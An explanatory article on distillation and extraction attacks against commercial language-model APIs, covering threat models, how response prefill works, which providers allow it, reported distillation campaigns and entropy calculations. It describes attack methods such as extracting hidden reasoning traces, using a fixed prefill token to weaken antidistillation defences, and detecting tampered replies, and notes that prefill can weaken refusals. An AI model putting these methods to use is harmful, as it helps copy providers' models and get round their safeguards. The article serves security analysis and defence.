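# Black-box and prefill access to language-model APIs in extraction and distillation attacks

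## Attacks through an API and the access they assume

A large language model is a program that continues text. The companies that build the strongest ones mostly keep the model's parameters, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour, on their own servers. They sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a request and receive the model's reply. Customers never receive the model itself, but they keep the replies, which contain information about it. A competitor with enough replies can train a cheaper model to behave much like the original. An outsider who sends the right requests can sometimes recover material that the provider meant to keep private, such as a passage from the training data.

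What an extraction or distillation attack can achieve depends on what the API accepts and returns. The most restrictive APIs accept only a prompt and return only text, which gives an attacker black-box access. Some APIs also let the customer write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers mostly use this feature, called response prefill, for routine purposes such as making a reply start in a particular format. It matters to attackers because it also changes the probabilities of everything that follows.

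### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings of characters that may be a whole common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ that the reply contains so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The provider's software draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the reply and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an unusual word near the start can lead to a very different reply.

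The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The software turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

A low temperature concentrates sampling on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. Some APIs return the logprob (the logarithm of the probability) of each chosen token along with the text, and often the main alternatives too. A customer who gets only text sees just the chosen tokens.

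Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread at a given position:

$$H_t = -\sum_v P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \,\log P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of tokens, when all are equally likely. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a reply can begin with only three tokens, "First", "Let" and "The", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.27 + 0.34 + 0.22 = 0.83 nats. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy drops to 0.44 nats. If the three tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.10 nats.

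Entropy depends on temperature, but usually more on the text so far. Almost any model assigns nearly all its probability to one continuation of "The capital of France is", but spreads it across many possible openings for a short story. An attacker with prefill access can therefore influence entropy by writing part of the text that the model continues.

### Copying a model and extracting what it holds

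In a distillation attack, the attacker trains their own model (the student) on the replies of a provider's model (the teacher) without the provider's permission. The student often has fewer parameters and a different architecture. The attack succeeds if the student performs well on the tasks the attacker cares about, whether or not its internals resemble the teacher's.

An extraction attack tries to recover specific information held in the model or by its provider, such as the model's parameters, and someone with access to the original could in principle check the result against it. Recovering parameters takes precise numerical output, so logprobs are far more useful than text. Many APIs once returned logprobs, but providers have since restricted them because of the extraction risk, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, ETH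 Zurich, 2026).

Hidden reasoning is a newer target. Many current models write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the final answer, and some providers show customers only a summary of it, as OpenAI does for its o-series models and Anthropic does for Claude 4. The attacker wants the full trace. The remaining target is memorised training text. A model can retain passages of its training data closely enough to reproduce them word for word, and the attacker tries to make it do so. This attack succeeds when the output matches the source document.

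These aims overlap in practice. A reasoning trace is excellent training material because it gives a student model the steps for breaking a problem down as well as the answer, so an attacker may extract traces to distil from them.

### The steps of a distillation attack

The attacker begins with prompts that cover the skill they want, for instance mathematics problems, programming tasks or a broad mix of instructions. They send these to the API and store the replies. They may then filter the collection, throwing out wrong answers where they can check them, deleting garbled passages or keeping only the most instructive examples. What remains is a file of prompt-and-reply pairs, and the attacker trains the student on it by supervised fine-tuning. For each pair the training procedure adjusts the student's parameters $\phi$ to reduce

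$$L(\phi) = -\sum_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which means raising the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher actually produced. The loss makes no distinction between good tokens and bad ones. If a nonsense word sits in the middle of a derivation, the student learns the nonsense word too, and a family of defences relies on exactly that: they alter the teacher's output so that it still serves a customer but makes poor training data.

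Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, ran the whole sequence in the laboratory, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. Both are open models from Alibaba. Jiang used 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. After training on the teacher's unaltered replies, the student solved 67.8% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When Jiang removed the worked steps and kept only the final answers, the figure fell to 31.4%. Programming performance did not suffer, plausibly because a finished program already contains most of its own working. Teacher and student came from the same family, which may make copying easier than between unrelated models, but the gap in mathematics is large enough to explain why attackers want the worked steps and why providers hide them.

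Jiang's attacker was deliberately naive, asking each prompt once and training on whatever came back. A defence that fails against this attacker will also fail against a better one, but stopping it doesn't prove that a defence works, because an attacker who cleans the data first may still succeed.

Real projects select and rework the answers they collect. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They could then reuse the costly o1 answers as training data without querying OpenAI again.

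### Campaigns against commercial models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and gave figures for each laboratory.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Capabilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning; grading answers against a rubric; politically safe versions of sensitive queries |
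| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | multi-step tasks with tools; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent; use and coordination of tools |

MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the total. The average across all accounts was fewer than 700 exchanges, which would not look strange for a single paying developer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent huge numbers of near-identical prompts, all on the same narrow skills. Resellers ran many of the accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

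Some of these requests went beyond collecting answers. DeepSeek used Claude in grading tasks as a reward model, a source of scores for training another model by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. The resulting explanation may not match any reasoning trace that led to the original response, but it can still be useful training text. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's actual reasoning traces.

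On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. They allege that the six companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting no later than the end of 2024, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also describe software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one, extraction of reasoning traces, and quality checks that look for signs of a defence in the replies. Their recommendations to American developers include subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA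 Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, although the agencies report that the attackers already check for such tampering.

Of the three companies Anthropic named, Moonshot has publicly denied distillation, but in response to a different charge. After it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, rumours spread that K3 was a distilled model. Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, rejected them and credited original work on the architecture, as 李 reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026). His denial does not address the February allegations about traffic. When the advisory came out, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), which includes no comment from MiniMax. China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless. It had already responded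 to the accusations over K3, saying that they lacked any evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models, in a statement available in English as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Some independent researchers also found the evidence on K3 insufficient, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

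Anthropic is well placed to know whether the traffic happened, and it lists its grounds: correlated IP addresses, shared payment methods, and request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust the attribution of a company with a commercial interest in it. There is much less evidence of how much the Chinese models owe to this traffic. By October Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven laboratories, but *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector. Anthropic's February account is good evidence that attackers will pay for volume, but it discusses only prompts and accounts, so it doesn't show whether they use prefill.

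### Writing down what the attacker can do

To judge whether a defence would have stopped these campaigns, a provider needs a threat model, which states what an attacker can see, send and spend. Most tests of defences that alter the teacher's output have left the threat model implicit. Libon and colleagues point out that the attacker in the usual test sends each prompt once and trains on the unfiltered text, as Jiang's did. They propose that every claim about a defence should specify a tuple $(Q, D, P)$. The query budget $Q$ is the total number of API calls the attacker can make, the data budget $D$ is the number of distinct prompts they have, and the interface profile $P$ describes what the API accepts, how it processes the output and what it returns.

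Researchers have usually combined $Q$ and $D$ into a single number, the size of the dataset, which leaves out how the attacker chooses to use the calls. An attacker with 5,000 mathematics problems and 10,000 calls can ask every problem twice, or ask each one once and use the remaining calls on problems where the first answer was wrong. With only 2,000 calls, the attacker has to choose which problems to ask at all.

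An attacker also needs different resources to increase each budget. A good new prompt takes work, especially if the attacker needs a known answer to check the reply against. Another call on an old prompt incurs a fee and slightly raises the risk of detection, and an attacker can get more calls by paying for a higher tier or opening more accounts. The distinction matters most when a defence damages replies at random, because a second call on the same prompt may return an undamaged reply. Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges is $Q$ summed over three attackers. The corresponding $D$ is unknown, and the near-identical prompts that Anthropic describes suggest that $Q$ is a poor guide to it.

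The framework doesn't count work on the attacker's own machines, such as filtering, rewriting and training the student, towards either budget, because the provider controls access to the API but not what happens to a reply afterwards. This computation still costs money. If it didn't, the attacker could train a comparable model from scratch without the API, and Libon and colleagues recommend considering the cost of that alternative when setting the budgets. Leaving local work out of the budgets prevents a defence from getting credit for damage that the attacker could repair without the API. This assumption may exaggerate the threat from a small operator with one rented graphics card, but it seems about right for the well-funded laboratories in the American accusations.

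The interface profile has three parts. Input channels are whatever the attacker can send or set. They always include the prompt and, depending on the API, may also include a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), sampling parameters such as temperature, the earlier turns of a conversation, and a response prefill. Provider-side processing is what the provider does to the model's output before returning it, such as applying safety and copyright filters, cutting overlong replies, and replacing a reasoning trace with a summary. Output channels are what the attacker receives, which is at least text and sometimes also logprobs or a record of the model's intermediate tool calls.

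Processing and defence can overlap. A provider may summarise traces to make replies faster, to hinder distillers, or both, and Libon and colleagues classify this step by its effect on the attacker, not by the provider's motive. Profiles can also change. In October 2026, Anthropic restricted customers' ability to modify the conversation history they send, as Zhou reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). This narrowed an input channel, so a result obtained under either the old or the new profile may not hold under the other.

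Black-box access and prefill access are then two values of $P$. Written as input channels, processing and output channels, they are

$$P_{\text{black-box}} = (\{\text{prompt}\},\ \varnothing,\ \{\text{text}\})$$

$$P_{\text{prefill}} = (\{\text{prompt},\ \text{prefill}\},\ \varnothing,\ \{\text{text}\})$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the provider does no processing. They differ in one component. Under black-box access the model draws the very first token of the reply from $P(y_1 \mid x)$. With prefill the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens as some string $a$, and the model's own draws begin with $P(y_{k+1} \mid x, a)$. The attacker sees no logits and no parameters in either case, and need not make a single extra call. Since everything else stays the same, an experimenter can hold $Q$ and $D$ fixed, switch prefill on, and put any change in the student down to that switch. Libon and colleagues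 did this with a defence called antidistillation sampling, and one fixed token was enough to weaken it. The comparison has practical weight because providers disagree about the feature: DeepSeek offers it, while Anthropic has removed it from its models since Claude Opus 4.6.

Many researchers use "black-box" for any attack that works without the model's parameters, and some therefore call a prefill attack black-box. Libon and colleagues apply the word in their abstract to any model accessible only through an API, which would include one that allows prefill, but in their experiments they reserve it for access without prefill. Two papers can therefore both report black-box results for attackers with different kinds of access.

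## How response prefill works and which providers allow it

A chat model handles a conversation as any language model handles text, by continuing a single sequence of tokens. Prefill lets the customer write the last few tokens of that sequence before the model continues it.

### From a list of messages to one sequence

The customer's software sends the API a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The usual roles are "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person asking and "assistant" for the model's replies. The server joins the messages with a chat template, a set of formatting rules that comes with the model. The template inserts special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is.

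Templates differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation describes two models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, that require different markers. A model performs much worse with markers that were not used in its training.

Suppose a customer asks "What is 17 + 25?", then sends the same question again with the reply prefilled with the word "First". In simplified form, the server builds these two sequences:

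| Position | Ordinary request | Request prefilled with "First" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the user's turn | marker that opens the user's turn |
| 2 | What is 17 + 25? | What is 17 + 25? |
| 3 | marker that closes the user's turn | marker that closes the user's turn |
| 4 | marker that opens the assistant's turn | marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| 5 | the model's first token | First |
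| 6 | the model's second token | the model's first token |

In the ordinary request, the server adds the marker at position 4 so that the model starts a reply. Without it, the model might continue the user's message. In the prefilled request, the customer's text follows that marker, and the server leaves out the marker that would normally close the message, so the model continues the same reply, perhaps with ", add the tens". Some APIs return only this new text, and the customer's software has to add "First" before it.

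Prefill requires leaving out the closing marker. If a server treats "First" as a finished message, it closes the turn and opens a second assistant turn. "First" then appears in the conversation as a complete answer, and the model may continue from it, repeat it or start again. Hugging Face's library has separate settings for opening a new turn and continuing the last one, and it raises an error if a developer turns on both.

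Templates for reasoning models put the reasoning trace in a separate block before the visible answer. If the customer prefills the answer, the template closes the reasoning block first, and the model can't continue reasoning inside it. If the customer prefills the reasoning field, the block stays open and the model continues the trace from the supplied words. Prefill access to a reasoning model can therefore mean control over the start of the answer, the start of the trace, or both, and a threat model should specify which.

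The tokenizer also has to split the supplied text into tokens, and where it splits the text can affect the output. When Anthropic still recommended prefill, its API rejected any prefix that ended in a space, probably because many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. A prefix ending in a space would then create a token split that was rare in the model's training data.

### Supplied text and generated text look the same

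Chat APIs are commonly stateless, meaning that the server does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next. The customer's software sends the whole history each time, including the model's earlier replies, and can change those replies before sending them back. In its API reference, OpenAI describes messages with the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model". The customer supplies both the role label and the text, so the model may not have written these messages.

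The model can't check either. Its input is a sequence of tokens, and a token carries no record of whether the model drew it or a person typed it. In the earlier example with three possible openings, the model began with "First" about 67% of the time. Whether the model draws "First" or the customer supplies it, the next token comes from the same distribution:

$$P(y_2 \mid x,\ y_1 = \text{First})$$

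Prefilling "First" raises the share of replies that begin with that word from 67% to 100%. The model continues from there just as it does in the 67% of replies that begin with "First" without prefill. A customer without prefill could in principle get the same replies by sending the prompt repeatedly and discarding replies that begin differently, but the rarer the opening, the more calls this would take.

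This equality assumes that the supplied text splits into the same tokens the model would have generated and that the server processes both requests the same way. The customer can supply a prefix that the model would almost never write, and the model will still continue it. The model may change direction a few words later, but it does so because of the words themselves, not because it has detected who wrote them.

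A provider can't tell who wrote a passage from the passage alone. It could store its replies and compare them with the text users send back, or attach a cryptographic signature to each reply and verify it later. *Preserved thinking* describes a check of this general kind that Anthropic now runs on the context around hidden reasoning.

Blocking prefill takes much less work, because the server only has to reject requests whose last message has the role "assistant". Claude Opus 4.6 returns an error if the conversation does not end with a user message. A customer of Google's coding tool Antigravity ran into this error in June 2026 and reported it on a Google forum in a post titled *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. The customer had not deliberately prefilled anything and could not tell whether Anthropic or Antigravity had changed something.

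Such a check does not cover assistant messages earlier in the history, so a customer can still submit complete replies that the model never wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this full-turn prefill and describes partial-turn prefill, in which the model continues an unfinished reply, as more powerful. Only partial-turn prefill fixes the first tokens of a new reply, and it is what distinguishes $P_{\text{prefill}}$ from $P_{\text{black-box}}$.

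### Ordinary uses and their substitutes

Developers used prefill mainly to control format. For example, a program might need a product's name, size and price as JSON, a text format that other software can read. Without prefill, the model may begin with a friendly sentence and end with an offer of further help, either of which would break the program. If the developer supplies the opening brace, the model goes straight to the first field. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* contains a similar example in which the prefix opens a block of Python code and a stop sequence ends the reply where the block closes, so the customer receives only code.

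Anthropic also used to suggest prefill for long role-play, where starting each reply with a character's name in brackets helped the model stay in character. Other developers used it to resume replies that had hit a length limit. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a researcher wanted to stop a model mid-reply, insert a few characters and let it continue as if it had written them.

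Structured outputs are the main replacement for using prefill to control format. The customer submits a schema listing the fields a reply must contain and the type of each, and the API constrains the reply to match. Anthropic took this feature out of beta on 29 January 2026, a week before it launched the first Claude model without prefill. Google has an equivalent, called a response schema. For classification, Anthropic suggests either structured outputs or a tool whose input must be one of a fixed list of labels. A schema gives the customer less control than a prefix because it sets the structure of a reply and usually leaves most of the wording to the model, but it does what most developers wanted.

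The tool route has since become a little less certain, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an error if customers try to force a tool call, as they once could with Claude models. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells customers to explain in the prompt when the tool applies and to use a strict mode that keeps the tool's input valid.

Prefill is harder to replace when it is used to continue an interrupted reply. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting the end of the interrupted reply in a new user message and asking the model to continue from there, or resending the original request. With the first method, the model begins a new turn, so it may repeat or rephrase text where the two replies meet. The researcher on the OpenAI forum tried sending only "Continue" and found that the model often started the whole reply again.

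Google lets customers resume a cut-off reply from its Gemini 4 models without prefill, according to Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*. When a streamed reply reaches the limit of 65,536 tokens for one request, the server returns an opaque continuation token. The customer sends it back with the original request, and the model continues, up to a total of 1,048,576 tokens. Google tells customers not to add the partial text themselves. A provider can therefore offer resumption without letting customers rewrite the beginning of the reply.

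Researchers who study how a model continues from a particular opening have no full substitute for prefill. Anthropic left prefill available to the automated auditor that tests Claude Opus 4.6 because prefill has some value in drawing out the model's descriptions of itself. The company told the model that scores those tests not to count behaviour after a partial-turn prefill as an opportunity for real-world misuse, since outside customers could no longer use such prefills.

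### What each provider allows

DeepSeek has offered prefill since 25 July 2024, when it announced the feature as chat prefix completion for the two models it then sold (DeepSeek, 2024). The feature is still in beta, and the sample code now uses a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A customer sends the request to a separate beta address, ends the message list with an assistant message and sets a parameter that marks this message as a prefix. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the customer can also supply reasoning text for that message when the model is in thinking mode. Customers can therefore control both the answer and the reasoning trace. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, so banning prefill in its API would protect less than the same ban at a company that keeps its weights private.

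Anthropic, by contrast, launched Claude Opus 4.6 without prefill support on 5 February 2026. Its *Claude Platform release notes* record the change in one sentence and give no reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February. Its entry in the notes doesn't mention prefill, but a Claude *Model Migration Guide* warns developers that both models reject it. The restriction has applied to every Claude model since.

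Anthropic says in its prompting guide that it removed prefill because models now follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer need it. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it adds that partial-turn prefill was "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Prefill can also weaken a model's refusals, so providers have a reason to restrict it besides its value to distillers. Anthropic doesn't mention distillation in either explanation, so the removal is weak evidence that the company saw prefill as a distillation risk, even though distillers lost the feature along with everyone else.

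Claude models from before the 4.6 generation still accept prefill, but fewer of them remain available each year. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, remains on its list of current models. Even on the older models, prefill does not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before answering. Prefill is therefore no use to a distiller who wants reasoning from the strongest available Claude model.

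Anthropic has withdrawn temperature control as well as prefill. Since the launch of Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, requests to its new Opus models fail if they set the temperature to anything but the default. Customers of these models have therefore lost two ways of influencing entropy.

Most of the evidence on how OpenAI's API handles a final assistant message comes from customers on its developer forum. In the thread about continuing after the last assistant message, one customer explains that the API always opens a new assistant turn, so the result varies by model. According to that customer, the original GPT-4 would usually continue the text, while other models might repeat it. In *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, another customer gave GPT-4o a single opening bracket and found that it started from scratch anyway. Both reports fit OpenAI's description of assistant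 messages as records of previous interactions, but neither is an official statement of policy. OpenAI's reference gives no reason for the design.

Google's reference for the Gemini API describes the "model" role, its name for the assistant, as a way to insert the model's messages into a multi-turn conversation. The reference neither documents prefill nor rules it out, but it lists an option to return logprobs for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. An API can therefore offer logprobs without documenting prefill, so a provider's policy on one kind of access is a poor guide to its policy on another.

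Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it and write the token sequence directly. By default, Hugging Face's text-generation software treats a final assistant message as a prefill and continues it. Users can also read the model's logits, so prefill adds little to what they could already learn. Prefill is still useful to researchers, who can run an open model behind a simulated API and switch prefill on or off.

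Companies that host open-weight models decide for themselves whether to allow prefill. In the forum thread *Add_generation_prompt and continue_final_message parameters*, the hosting company Groq confirms that it supports prefill, and a customer writes that most other hosts accept the settings for continuing a message. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, a tool that connects to many APIs, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting prefill. The Anthropic entry now holds only for older Claude models, so a list by company can mislead.

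| Models | Can the customer prefill the reply? | Date | Provider's reason for a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek API | yes, in beta; also the reasoning text in thinking mode | since 25 July 2024, still offered in 2026 | no restriction |
| Claude before the 4.6 generation | yes, but not with extended thinking | still true in November 2026 for models not yet retired | none given for the exception |
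| Claude Opus 4.6 | no, the request returns an error | 5 February 2026 | better instruction following; past misuse also noted |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models | no, the request returns an error | from 17 February 2026 | better instruction following |
| OpenAI API | no documented support; assistant messages count as history | undated reference, as of December 2026 | none given |
| Gemini API on Google Cloud | not documented either way | undated reference that covers Gemini 4, so late 2026 | none given |
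| Self-hosted open-weight models | yes, through the software that runs the model | undated documentation, as of December 2026 | no provider to impose one |

### Asking for an opening instead

A customer without prefill can still write "Begin your answer with the word First" in the prompt, and current models will usually comply. For many developers this works just as well, which is Anthropic's argument for removing the feature. It is not equivalent for someone who wants to study or exploit the model's probabilities, because the model still generates the first word itself instead of continuing from text the customer supplied.

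Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the same prompt with the added instruction, and $a$ is the desired opening. With prefill, the reply always begins with $a$, whereas with the instruction it does so with probability $P(a \mid x')$, which may be close to 1 but depends on the model and on how strange the opening is. The model might write an introductory sentence first, put the opening in quotation marks or decline. Anthropic advises developers to strip out any preamble that still appears.

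The instruction also stays in the context after the model follows it, so the next token comes from $P(y_{k+1} \mid x', a)$, whereas prefill gives $P(y_{k+1} \mid x, a)$. If the opening is one common word, the two distributions are probably close. But a long or unnatural opening has to appear in full in the instruction, and the model may infer from it what the customer wants and adapt the rest of the reply. A distiller can delete the instruction from the stored prompts before training a student, but the model still generated the replies with the instruction in its context. An experimenter using the instruction instead of prefill could not tell whether a change in the student came from the opening or from the instruction.

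The gap is wider with a reasoning model such as Claude Opus 5.5, which always has thinking switched on. The model may produce a long reasoning trace, with the instruction in its context throughout, before it writes the requested "First" in its visible answer. Asking for that word gives the customer no direct control over how the trace begins. On DeepSeek's API, the customer can supply the beginning of the trace.

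A provider that alters the model's token choices to spoil its output for distillation can also alter a requested opening, because the model generates that opening. With prefill, the caller supplies the opening, so the provider can only start altering token choices at the first token after the prefix.

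## How a fixed prefix changes the entropy of later tokens

A prefix can lower or raise the entropy of later tokens. Extra context never increases entropy on average, but that average is taken over all the contexts that could occur, and a customer who prefills a reply supplies only one.

### Three entropies for one token

Let $Y_t$ stand for the token at position $t$ before the model has drawn it. The chain rule splits the entropy of a whole reply of $N$ tokens into one term for each position:

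$$H(Y_1, \dots, Y_N \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} H(Y_t \mid x, Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1})$$

Each term on the right is the entropy of the next token, averaged over all possible sequences of earlier tokens, with each sequence weighted by the probability that the model writes it.

People use "the entropy of a later token" for three different quantities, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a model writes two-token replies. The first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the second token is always $c_1$. After B, it is equally likely to be $c_1$, $c_2$, $c_3$ or $c_4$. The entropies below are in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

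| Quantity | Formula | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| marginal entropy | $H(Y_2 \mid x)$ | $c_1$ has probability 0.925, the others 0.025 each | 0.50 bits |
| entropy averaged over sampled prefixes | $H(Y_2 \mid x, Y_1)$ | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 | 0.20 bits |
| entropy after the chosen prefix A | $H(Y_2 \mid x, Y_1 = A)$ | one certain token | 0 bits |
| entropy after the chosen prefix B | $H(Y_2 \mid x, Y_1 = B)$ | four equally likely tokens | 2 bits |

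The marginal entropy is the uncertainty of someone who knows the prompt but hasn't seen the first token. Seeing that token lowers the uncertainty from 0.50 to 0.20 bits on average. This agrees with the theorem in TU Berlin's *Joint Entropy and Conditional Entropy* that $H(Y \mid X) \le H(Y)$, with equality only when the two variables are independent. After B, though, the entropy is 2 bits, about four times the marginal value. This is consistent with the theorem because the inequality applies to the average over first tokens, and B is rare, so it has little weight in the average.

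### The right baseline for prefill

Without prefill, the model still conditions on the tokens it has already drawn. In the example, the entropy at the second position is 0 bits in nine ordinary replies out of ten and 2 bits in the tenth, which averages 0.20 bits. Prefilling A makes it 0 every time, while prefilling B makes it 2. The effect of prefill is therefore a change from 0.20 bits. Measuring from the marginal entropy of 0.50 bits would wrongly attribute to prefill the reduction from 0.50 to 0.20 that ordinary generation already achieves.

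For longer replies, let $h(a)$ be the average entropy per token of the text that follows a prefix $a$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model would write $a$ by itself. Prefilling $a$ changes the average by

$$\Delta(a) = h(a) - \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid x)\, h(a') = (1-p)\,[\,h(a) - h_{\text{other}}\,]$$

where the sum runs over all openings of the same length and $h_{\text{other}}$ is the average over every opening except $a$. For A this gives 0.1 × (0 − 2) = −0.2 bits, and for B it gives 0.9 × (2 − 0) = +1.8 bits.

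These changes cancel exactly when weighted by the model's own probabilities: 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0. Prefill therefore does not inherently lower later entropy, and if some openings lower it, others must raise it.

The factor $1-p$ limits how much prefilling a likely opening can change the average entropy. If a model already begins 67% of its replies with "First", prefilling that word changes the average by only a third of the gap between those replies and the rest. Prefilling an opening that the model would almost never write changes the average by nearly the whole gap, and only measurement can show whether it rises or falls.

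The cancellation assumes that the provider does not alter the tokens the model samples. A defence that alters the first token changes the baseline, because it also changes which openings customers get without prefill.

### Measuring entropy along a reply

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tracked how entropy develops over the course of a reply. They report it as a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token:

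$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_1, \dots, Y_N \mid x)\right)$$

The formula treats generation as a path through a tree. A tree that splits into $B$ branches at each of $N$ levels has $B^N$ endpoints, and $\exp(H)$ is the effective number of different replies, so setting the two equal gives $B$. A branching factor of 1 means every token is certain, and a factor of 2 corresponds to two equally likely tokens at each position. The two-token example has a branching factor of 1.26.

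There are too many possible replies to sum over, so Yang and colleagues sampled 50 per prompt and averaged over them. For short replies, they computed the exact entropy at each position. For long ones, they averaged $-\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ over the $N$ sampled tokens, which takes less computation. Each term's expected value equals the entropy at that position, and the deviations are uncorrelated across positions, so the variance of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this estimate became reliable within about 20 tokens.

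With few samples, the estimates are too low because they miss rare paths with high entropy, so comparisons between related models are more reliable than the absolute values. The method also needs the model's probabilities, so an attacker who receives only text can benefit from low entropy but cannot measure it.

The branching factor is an average, so it doesn't show where in the reply the choices fall. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two invented distributions over two-token replies. In the evenly branching one, each position has two equally likely tokens. In the front-loaded one, the first position has four equally likely tokens and the second token is then certain. Both have a branching factor of 2, but prefilling the first token leaves two possible second tokens in the evenly branching distribution and only one in the front-loaded distribution.

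### Alignment training and the decline along a reply

The main experiments used base versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, which are trained only to continue text, and aligned versions, which are trained further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. The tasks were answering exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, writing news and stories, writing under a list of banned words, and continuing strings of random tokens. At each position, the software sampled at temperature 1 from only the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

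Aligned models had branching factors 2 to 5 times lower than their base versions. The gap was widest at the start of the reply, where it was tenfold in some cases (about 12 versus about 1.2, or 2.5 versus 0.18 nats of entropy per token). The gap depends heavily on the setting. At temperature 0.6 on science and mathematics questions, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its aligned version 1.28.

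These figures matter for prefill because commercial APIs mostly sell aligned models. If the entropy at the start of a model's response is already near 0.18 nats, an ordinary first word can lower it only slightly, while a strange prefix can raise it much more.

Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as a reply gets longer, though not at every token, in both base and aligned models. It fell even for random strings, where the model has no argument or answer to work towards, so progress towards a conclusion can't fully explain the decline. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the growing amount of text the model has already generated, which narrows what comes next.

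The decline in entropy may depend partly on the sampling method. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) let the base model Llama-3.1-70B continue web text without discarding unlikely tokens. As the text grew longer, entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1 and fell at lower temperatures. Yang and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens, which made up a tenth of the probability. This keeps surprising tokens out of the text much as a lower temperature does, which could explain the difference. The two experiments also used different prompts.

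Reasoning models start with an even lower branching factor than ordinary aligned models. Yang and colleagues compared aligned Llama models with Llama models trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, cutting all replies to the same length. The reasoning models had the lower branching factor at every length, including the shortest, so their longer replies cannot fully explain the difference.

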